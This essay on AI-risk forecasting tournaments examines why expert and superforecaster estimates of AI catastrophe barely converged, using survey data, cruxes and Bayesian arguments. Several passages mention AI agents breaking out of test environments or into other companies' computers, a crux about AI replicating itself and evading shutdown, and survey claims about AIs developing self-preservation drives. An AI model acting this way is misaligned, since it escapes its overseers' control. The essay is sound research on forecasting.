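AI has progressed faster since 2022 than most of the tournament's participants expected. Many of the 2023 skeptics distrusted theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, so events since then should test their views better than eight weeks of argument did. Those events have clearly changed forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It is harder to tell whether they have changed risk estimates, because hardly anyone has asked the same people the same question about catastrophe twice.

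### The tournament's forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The tournament had 59 questions by another count, so the figure of 172 presumably includes each date or part separately. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities the two groups had given to four AI results that came true.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
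|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. The experts' probability of 8.6% is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

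Including the Olympiad question slightly exaggerates the error. Forecasters had to predict the year of the medal, so FRI could settle the question in 2025 only because the medal had come early. Without that question, the averages are 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, which is still poor for both.

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so a fairer ratio is probably nearer to the two to four that each result gives alone. An observer in 2022 who trusted both groups equally about extinction from AI would have put the risk at about 1.7%, halfway between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Giving the experts three times as much weight as the superforecasters would raise that estimate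 to 2.3%.

That adjustment makes sense only if people who forecast test scores accurately are also more reliable about extinction, and the XPT gives little reason to think they are. FRI sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' long-run risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

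The accuracy scores cover much more than AI, however. Someone who foresaw the progress in language models but misjudged the price of hydrogen could end up in the middle of the ranking. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

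Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. People could score well on these by expecting little change, so the scores are a poor test of whether they would recognise an exception.

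Even a test consisting only of AI questions might not settle the main dispute, because a superforecaster can admit to being badly wrong about AI's performance in mathematics and still think extinction very unlikely. Even assuming that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median extinction estimate only a sixth of the experts'. A high score on MATH is much weaker evidence than the arrival of AGI, so it should have changed their estimates less.

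More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. This question is a clearer test of their disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but it won't show what AGI does to people afterwards.

More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. His own forecasts from March 2025 also predicted slower progress than occurred.

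### The missing second survey

FRI doesn't appear to have published new long-run risk estimates from the XPT's participants since these results came in, or to have questioned the 22 people from the 2023 project again. Its 2024 study of conditional trees questioned eight superforecasters from that project, but that was before the Olympiad gold.

One of the 2023 cruxes is whether the XPT's superforecasters, "again surveyed in 2030", will have a median estimate of at least 5% for existential risk from AI. That threshold is about thirteen times their 2022 median for extinction from AI, which was 0.38%. The 2023 skeptics gave a 5% chance that the median would reach the threshold, and the concerned group gave a 30% chance.

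Under the averaging rule, a superforecaster whose estimate is 0.38% can give at most a 7.6% chance that it will reach 5%. The concerned group's 30% doesn't break this rule, because it is a forecast of other people's beliefs. The two groups made quite different predictions about whether events would change superforecasters' minds. A survey could show which prediction was closer, and one would be useful now because many of the surprises have already happened.

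### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

Nearly all the 2023 cruxes have until 2030 to resolve. Many can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but they can't resolve "no" until the deadline. A check in 2026 will therefore tend to find the events that happened quickly.

The table covers four cruxes on which there is something to report. The middle columns list the concerned group's median first and the skeptics' second.

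| Crux | Chance given in 2023 | Risk estimate if it happens | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | No such finding known |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Probably met, subject to a panel's ruling |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.20% | AI about level with top humans on other tests |
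| XPT superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | Survey due in 2030 |

#### The evaluator crux

The strongest shared crux concerns METR's evaluations. It resolves as "yes" if METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated" outside a controlled setting. The models must show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The evaluator decides what counts as effective, and a panel of experts settles disagreements between evaluators.

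No evaluator appears to have announced a finding that covers all three abilities, so the criteria have not been met. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment or into another company's computers may have acquired resources, but the question also requires a workable plan for copying itself, success at avoiding shutdown, and an evaluator's conclusion that leading models can do all three. People may reasonably find a break-in alarming long before anyone can resolve the crux.

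The absence of a finding is also weak evidence. Yael, the concerned participant in the median pair, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of such a finding by the end of 2030 at 31.5%. Yael's risk estimate would be 30.5% with the finding and 19.4% without it. If the chance of a finding was spread evenly over the period, three and a half years without one should have reduced it to about 20%. That would lower Yael's risk estimate by 1.3 points, to about 21.6%, so this crux could have moved even a person who cared about it very little. The calculation leaves out everything else that has happened, which is a great deal, so it isn't an estimate of what Yael now thinks.

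#### Cruxes about what AI can do

The mathematics crux has come closest to a "yes". The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, is on both lists and was proved with AI in November 2026. The proof counts if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people found its key pieces by prompting an AI system.

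*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so about a year later. The timing probably surprised even people who had been thinking about AI much more recently than 2023.

Yet the 2023 participants had said that such a feat would hardly change their risk estimates. The skeptics' median estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's would be 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, so the feat might slightly reassure the typical concerned participant. One possible reason is that AI capable of original mathematics could help with alignment research. The skeptics also thought the feat more likely than the concerned group did, which is some evidence that their low estimates of extinction risk didn't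 come merely from underrating AI's abilities.

The forecasting crux also can't have resolved yet, because it requires a 2030 contest on 100 questions between an AI and a team of ten superforecasters. But AI already does about as well as the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close. He cites FRI's July 2026 announcement that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own test. He isn't a neutral judge, since he works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but he had previously been skeptical of them.

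He publicly changed his mind after a year of results contradicted a specific belief. But that belief was about what AI can do, and he could have changed it without altering his view of catastrophe. In 2023, the median skeptic gave this crux no value as information about existential risk.

Every crux requires a conditional forecast, and it is less certain that AI can take over this kind of forecasting. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But he lists conditional forecasts, such as how a given election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges.

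### One question, asked twice

The best evidence that events have changed beliefs comes from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts from industry, academia and policy (339 at the start), superforecasters and members of the public. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel answered a question repeated from the first wave nine months earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists gave a probability for each level, and FRI used these to calculate an expected level. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who completed both waves, including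 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Mean expected level in 2040 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters, experts and the public all moved up, and the superforecasters moved most. The gap between superforecasters and experts narrowed by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, although nobody had asked the two groups to debate each other. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

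This looks better than the result of the 2023 discussions, in which eight weeks of argument closed only a fifth of the gap, measured in percentage points. The comparison is loose, though, because a level on this scale can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Events also may not be the only cause. FRI publishes the panel's forecasts, so superforecasters could have seen that experts expected more from AI and adjusted their answers.

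Individual answers also moved a lot, even though the means changed little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. If events were pushing everyone in the same direction, there should have been fewer large falls. Some of the movement was probably noise, and some participants may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same news.

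The question measures AI's importance, not its danger. A cure for most diseases and a war between machines could both count as level 9. Superforecasters had raised their forecast of AI's impact the most, but in the same wave 69.8% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

#### Timelines

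A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. A person can shorten theirs without raising their risk estimate, for example if they think AI will reach that level sooner but be easy to control.

In Wave 8, respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, AI had to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

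The superforecasters also expected faster progress on METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. Comparing those forecasts with the 2026 ones can't establish that events have since changed superforecasters' views relative to experts', because the experts are different people. LEAP's panel is much larger and more varied than the XPT's group of AI experts, and its experts' dates may look late in 2026 because FRI recruited people with longer timelines. FRI also didn't ask the panel this question in the first wave, so nobody's answers can be compared over time.

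AI progress exceeded some of the new forecasts before the survey closed. When it opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

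### Estimates of catastrophe in 2026

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, almost the same definition as the XPT's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites two other figures from the same wave without mentioning a scenario.

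| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI's write-up of the wave gives no median catastrophe forecast for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether they have moved from the 2.13% they gave in 2022. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of whether events had persuaded them.

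The experts' figures don't show a change of mind either. Even when told to assume rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a lower estimate for 2100 than the XPT's experts had given without that assumption. FRI asked a different and broader group for LEAP, which is a simpler explanation for the lower estimate than experts having become less worried since 2022.

The experts' figures for 2030 are almost equal, but the 2022 forecast covered about eight years and the 2026 forecast covered about four and a half. Spread evenly, 0.35% over the longer period is 0.043% a year, and 0.3% over the shorter one is 0.065% a year. By this measure the LEAP experts were more worried about the next few years than the XPT experts had been, though their lower figure for 2050 suggests the opposite. Only a comparison of the same people's answers at both times would show whether anyone's belief had changed.

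Comparisons with the 2023 collaboration are even worse, because it asked about extinction or permanent collapse. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count in LEAP and the XPT, but not in the 2023 collaboration unless extinction or permanent collapse followed.

It is fairer to compare the two LEAP scenarios with each other, since the same panel answered both at the same time. The experts' median is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. If an expert at 2% for 2050 became convinced that progress would be rapid and adopted the group's 5%, their log-odds would rise by 0.95, about twice the amount by which eight weeks of discussion narrowed the 2023 gap. But like the conditional forecasts in 2023, this is only a prediction of how people would react.

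Government action can also change people's forecasts, as it did for three of the concerned participants in 2023. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Forecasting Research Institute staff did not count this as such a restriction because the models had already been released. A panellist could still have found the suspension reassuring or alarming and changed their risk estimate that day.

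Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a one-in-three chance of one by 2035.

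The nearest question from 2023 set a higher threshold for deaths but a lower one for damage: whether AI would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The skeptics said such an event would raise their median estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.25%, and the concerned group said it would raise theirs from 25% to 32%. These changes would narrow the gap between the groups by 0.57 in log-odds, slightly more than the eight weeks of discussion narrowed it, but widen it from 25 to 32 in percentage points.

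## Why the exercises moved people so little

FRI's two exercises narrowed the gap between the two sides' medians by similar amounts, 0.45 in log-odds in 2022 and 0.47 in 2023, even though they were run very differently. The first had 169 people, who argued in writing and divided their attention among dozens of questions, while the second had 22 people, who spent eight weeks on AI alone. Most of the narrowing both times came from worried people becoming a little less worried, while the doubters hardly moved.

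An explanation has to cover both groups, and several of the usual explanations fit only one. More than one explanation may be true.

### Too little contact

Some XPT participants thought people changed their minds so little partly because they barely engaged with each other. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one blamed fading effort. By the time the superforecasters and experts met, they had been forecasting for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Another found the work so demanding that their motivation wore off. Damien Laird, also a participant, had often had conversations in which both people changed their beliefs, but perhaps never in a written thread with long waits between replies. During the tournament, Laird kept wanting to set up calls.

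The worried side may not have argued its case well either. Rosenberg and colleagues quote McCluskey, the worried superforecaster, who said he was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with smart people who thought recent progress was hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear AI, that he had mostly forgotten such people existed.

Fatigue and slow comment threads probably weren't the main reason the exercises moved people so little. The 2023 project had moderators and regular calls, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on a single subject, so it should have done much better if limited contact was the main obstacle. But the gap narrowed by almost the same amount in log-odds, and about as many skeptics lowered their estimates as raised them.

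Even 80 hours may still have been too little, since each person spent only about four of them speaking to opponents. Defenders of this explanation can always ask for more time, but at some point they need to show that extra time helps.

Team loyalty is harder to rule out. The participant who cited fading effort thought other causes mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The 2023 project could have had the same problem, because it recruited two opposing groups. In its final survey, one skeptic, Blake, was still writing about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team".

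### The arguments were already familiar

An argument that someone has already taken into account shouldn't change their estimate again. This explanation predicts that newcomers will move and veterans won't. At Harvard, people who knew little about the arguments beforehand moved most. It also predicts that veterans will respond to news, which fits the 2023 concerned group. Most of that group knew the subject well, and three of the six who lowered their estimates cited regulation or public attention.

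This explanation fits the skeptics less well. If the superforecasters were new to the case for AI risk in 2022, they should have become more worried, as the Harvard newcomers did. If the tournament was too crowded for them to absorb the case, the 2023 reading list and expert sessions should have made them more worried. The explanation works for them only if they had understood and rejected the arguments before they gave their first estimates. That is possible, but it wouldn't explain why they rejected them.

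Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. In the survey of 111 AI specialists, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term well.

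People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but this isn't strong evidence that learning the arguments makes people worried. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worried people also have more reason to read about the risks. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who would know the terms and take the danger seriously. When Field gave people a short text to read, their views barely changed.

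People can also have met an argument without knowing its name. Among Field's specialists, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some specialists must have held the belief without being familiar with the term.

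### Different standards of evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups disagree about more than AI. Both accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they differ on which claim is extraordinary. The skeptics think it is the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thinks it is the claim that people will carry on safely alongside something smarter than they are.

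The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. Blake told Wesley, from the concerned group, that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. The concerned group often reasoned from what humans had done to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. Blake's answer to this sort of comparison was that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has set out to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

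Teshi, from the concerned group, noticed that skeptics tended to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed what must go right for it to survive. Suppose one person thinks extinction requires five failures and assigns each a 30% chance, given the earlier ones. The probability of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Another person thinks survival requires five successes and assigns each an 80% chance, given the earlier ones. The probability of survival is then 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves 67% for extinction.

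Neither person gives an extreme probability for any single step. If a good argument persuades the first person to raise the probability of one failure from 30% to 40%, their overall estimate rises only from 0.24% to 0.32%. An opponent could bring that estimate anywhere near 67% only by changing how the first person sets up the problem.

If standards of evidence are the obstacle, people should respond to the kind of evidence they trust, and there are a few signs that they do. One concerned participant had reasoned from how often non-human species died out after humans appeared, and lowered their estimate after learning that this happened less often than they had thought. Among the skeptics, Kim expected to go from 0.02% to 5%, and Gus from 0.5% to 5%, if evaluators found that AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But these are only predictions, and Kim gave the finding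 a 0.1% chance.

Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the skeptics doubted that the world would change as quickly as the technology. This doubt is clearest in their forecasts of economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest among the concerned participants, 15%.

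Karger also suggested to 80,000 Hours that the groups may disagree about how fragile the world is. In the XPT, experts gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. The experts' estimate for extinction from any cause was six times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters seem to have especially doubted that a disaster would leave almost nobody alive.

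Those doubts explain only part of the disagreement about AI. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%. That gap is 3.8 in log-odds, compared with 5.8 for existential catastrophe at the start of the project. So the difficulty of killing the last survivors or preventing their recovery may account for about a third of the original gap.

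Neither side applied its standard consistently, which weakens this explanation. Kim argued that AIs would want to stop people from developing other, deadly AIs. Dean, another skeptic, argued that deceiving people would use up an AI's resources and make it perform worse. These arguments are no less theoretical than instrumental convergence, but their conclusions are reassuring. The concerned group, meanwhile, cited measured trends in computing power and efficiency. Some people may have chosen a standard of evidence to suit a conclusion they already held.

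The agreement about asteroids, where both groups could consult a record of past impacts, suggests that standards of evidence matter, but it doesn't show where those standards come from. Rosenberg and colleagues mention professional training, personality and social incentives among the possibilities, and admit they don't know.

### Nobody would find out who was right

Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues warned that forecasters of existential risk get very slow feedback on their accuracy. In their 2025 journal article on the XPT, they use this to explain the lack of convergence. Someone forecasting next year's unemployment rate will soon face consequences for ignoring inconvenient evidence, but someone forecasting extinction by 2100 probably never will. That person can look for evidence that supports what they already believe, with little risk of embarrassment.

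The article offers two findings in support. People who strongly believed in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. We would expect both findings if they had grown used to evidence that agreed with them and let themselves make extreme forecasts only when they didn't expect to be scored.

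But an honest forecaster could produce the same pattern in the long-range forecasts. Someone who believes that AI will be fairly harmless until it can overpower people, and then very dangerous, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, however they came to hold that belief. People also commonly overestimate how many others agree with them, whether or not the deadline is distant.

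The superforecasters are harder for this theory to explain, because they moved even less and their forecasts don't show the same signs in reverse. If they were also looking for confirmation, we might expect them to have unusual doubts only about the long run and to underestimate other people's concern. But they were at least as good as the experts at predicting what both groups would say. They also gave lower probabilities than the experts did to AI achievements that came true within three years, so their doubts extended to questions they expected to be scored on.

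Some of the doubters' estimates seem extreme. Seven XPT forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero. No evidence could raise that figure, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds and zero times anything is zero. Still, a very low estimate for something that has never happened isn't proof of bias.

Past feedback might even have made the superforecasters harder to persuade. They had earned their reputation on short-range questions, where expecting little change is often right, and they may have carried that habit over to a question it suits less well. If so, they moved so little because of what they learned from past scoring, rather than because of the absence of scoring.

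We could test the theory by checking whether people update more on questions that someone will score. The XPT has too few paired answers to its shorter-run questions to help much. The two groups did move towards each other on computing power in 2030, for which the organisers had promised accuracy bonuses. This fits the theory, but it is only one question, and relevant data is easier to find on computing power than on extinction.

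### Waiting for one's own side

Each group's best crux for 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. People may defer to their peers' opinions, or they may infer that something important must have happened to change them. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was mostly inference.

The size of the expected updates gives a rough check. If the alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, a concerned participant who copied them would halve their own. Riley would do that, but the group's median would fall to about a quarter of its starting value. Many participants must have been thinking about what could have reassured the researchers so much, not just the researchers' numbers.

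If the median XPT superforecaster reached 5%, about thirteen times the 2022 figure, the skeptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%. That is nearly as large a proportional increase as their peers', but to a much lower level. Either deference or inference could produce this pattern. The answers to this question are also unusually unreliable. Four of the thirteen sets of answers that FRI dropped as incoherent or implausible were about this crux.

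Dependence on peers could keep a whole group from changing its estimates, because members with private doubts would all wait for somebody else to move first. We would then expect a group's members to stay close together or move together. The skeptics did neither, since five raised their estimates and four lowered them. In the concerned group, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates grew slightly, from 3.80 to 3.91 in log-odds.

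In the clearest case of deference, a skeptic raised an estimate only from 0.01% to 0.02% because most people's estimates were higher. The new estimate was still far below the skeptics' median.

Distrust of the other side seems to matter more than loyalty to one's own. Most skeptics expected to ignore any change of mind among the alignment researchers. If people disregard an opponent's opinion, the opponent can persuade them only by argument, and they may not take those arguments seriously if they already think the opponent reasons badly.

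### The organisers chose people with strong views

FRI recruited people for the 2023 project because their estimates were far apart. People who have reasoned their way to an unusual position and can defend it well may be especially hard to persuade.

The XPT suggests that this selection wasn't decisive. Its organisers chose people for expertise or forecasting skill, not for their estimates of AI risk, and the gap still narrowed by about the same amount. Within the concerned group, the people with the most extreme initial estimates also moved the most. The three largest changes in log-odds came from the two most worried members, who began at 60% and 65%, and the least worried, who began at 4%.

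However extreme their views were, many participants described them as far from settled. Stella, from the concerned group, called one forecast a very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate. Gus thought long-range forecasts of this kind were very unreliable. People this unsure of their numbers should be easy to move, unless they are quite sure of the reasoning behind those numbers.

Personality may also have affected who took part and what they believed. One commenter on the XPT announcement pointed out that joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an expert. The experts who joined and stayed to the end may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to accept that AI could cause human extinction this century.

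Some early reviewers of the 2023 report suspected something similar. The skeptics had spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests conscientiousness. The reviewers thought the concerned group might score higher on openness to experience. Neither exercise appears to have included a personality test, so this is a guess. It also doesn't obviously explain why people moved so little, since people open to new ideas should be easier to persuade.

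### Perhaps small updates were rational

The participants received little new evidence about AI from each other. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants began with different assumptions and then mostly talked and read comments. A skeptic who starts with a 0.1% estimate of the risk also can't coherently think a large rise in that estimate is likely. On this view, beliefs changed little even though nothing went wrong in either exercise.

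But an opponent's opinion can itself be evidence. Aumann's agreement theorem, which the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 and on which double crux is partly based, shows how much it can matter. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities P and then learn different things, so that their estimates of an event E are

q₁ = P(E given what the first person knows) and q₂ = P(E given what the second person knows).

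The two estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, know that they both know them, and so on without end. In that case, q₁ must equal q₂.

To prove this, we group together the possible states of the world that the first person can't tell apart, then do the same separately for the second person. If the estimates are common knowledge, there is a set of possibilities M that includes the real world, is a union of whole groups for each person, and within which each person's own estimate stays the same. The first person's estimate is q₁ in every one of their groups within M, so their average estimate over M, which is P(E given M), is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives P(E given M) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

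Suppose two doctors each give a patient a 50% chance of having a disease. Each then privately runs an independent test that is right 80% of the time. One gets a positive result and goes to 80%, and the other gets a negative result and goes to 20%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's result. The results cancel, so both doctors return to 50%. If both results had been positive, both doctors would have gone from 80% to 94%. They reach agreement without giving any reasons, and the number they agree on isn't always between the two they shared.

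By that standard, the 2023 participants should have agreed soon after seeing each other's estimates, but they gave those estimates very little weight. If the whole change in the medians came from averaging with the other side in log-odds, the skeptics gave the concerned group's estimates a weight of about 3%, and the concerned group gave the skeptics' estimates about 5%. Treating the other side as equals would have meant a weight of 50%. The 3% and 5% figures are probably too high, because hardly anyone said they had moved out of respect for the other side's opinion.

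Two of the theorem's assumptions clearly fail here. One is that people start from the same prior. If two people begin 5.8 apart in log-odds and agree exactly on the strength of each piece of evidence, every piece moves them by the same amount and they stay 5.8 apart. People have no agreed starting probability for an event that has never happened, so nobody can show either of them that their prior is wrong.

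However, a different prior isn't a complete defence, because something led the person to hold it. If Blake realised that they would have started with a much higher estimate had they worked in AI safety, they should be a little less sure of their low one. Aumann's theorem doesn't determine how much less, because it assumes a common prior.

The participants also didn't trust each other's reasoning, which the theorem requires them to do. In the example, each doctor can infer the other's test result only because both know that the other uses probability correctly. A skeptic who thinks alignment researchers have talked themselves into a theory can't infer their evidence from their estimates in the same way. Some distrust was reasonable, because many people on both sides gave hasty or inconsistent answers.

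The requirement that people know each other's estimates came closer to being met, at least after participants had seen them. If the most worried XPT participants lowered their estimates after learning that others were less worried than they had assumed, that was a small, partial example of the process Aumann described.

Different priors can't be the full explanation, because the groups disagreed about what new evidence would mean. If evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown, the skeptics' median would rise from 0.10% to 1%, an increase of 2.3 in log-odds, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. If the groups had differed only in their priors, both would have moved by the same amount in log-odds.

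### Is AI unusual?

Beliefs also moved little in exercises on other topics. Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations in other fields reported a shift in beliefs in only about a third of their answers, and the XPT's participants converged very little on some of the other long-run risks it covered.

A recent dispute in psychology ended better. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together the two camps. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community.

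Language models sorted the competing claims and proposed experiments. The researchers refined these into two studies and registered their plans in advance. The overestimate was indeed greater in such cases. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

Tetlock worked on this project and on both of FRI's exercises, so the general approach was similar. But the psychologists could run the experiment they were arguing about, while FRI's participants had only arguments and forecasts. Their best shared crux was an evaluation that might not produce an answer until 2030. The psychologists' project is a single success, and Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with other ways of settling disputes. But it suggests that adversaries can change their minds when they agree on a test and then see the result.

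A fairer comparison would put people who disagree just as strongly about some other long-range question through the same eight weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among the studies they would like to see. Until someone runs it, we can't tell whether AI is special or whether any argument about the distant future would change beliefs just as little.

Several of the explanations would lead us to expect similar results from the exercises so far. The table lists a way to distinguish each explanation from the others.

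| Explanation | What the existing data show | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and written threads | Calls and many more hours on AI brought about the same narrowing | The 2023 project largely did; this is unlikely to be the main reason |
| Team loyalty | Both exercises set two camps against each other | Mix the groups from the start and don't reveal who belongs to which |
| Familiar arguments | Fits the concerned group; among skeptics, looks the same as finding the arguments weak | Record estimates before people first meet the arguments, and again after each one |
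| Standards of evidence | The groups agree about asteroids, but both use theory when it suits them | See whether the same people trust theory in debates unrelated to AI |
| No accuracy feedback | Fits strong believers in AI risk better than superforecasters | Compare the same people's updates on scored and unscored questions |
| Dependence on peers | People expect to follow their peers, but neither group moved as a block | Say that peers changed their minds for a reason the person already knows; only deference predicts an update |
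| Selection for strong views | The XPT didn't select for them and narrowed the gap about as much | Put undecided people through the same eight weeks |
| Rational small updates | Fits both groups, but hard to tell apart from different standards of evidence | Have both sides agree how much a result should count, then show it to them |
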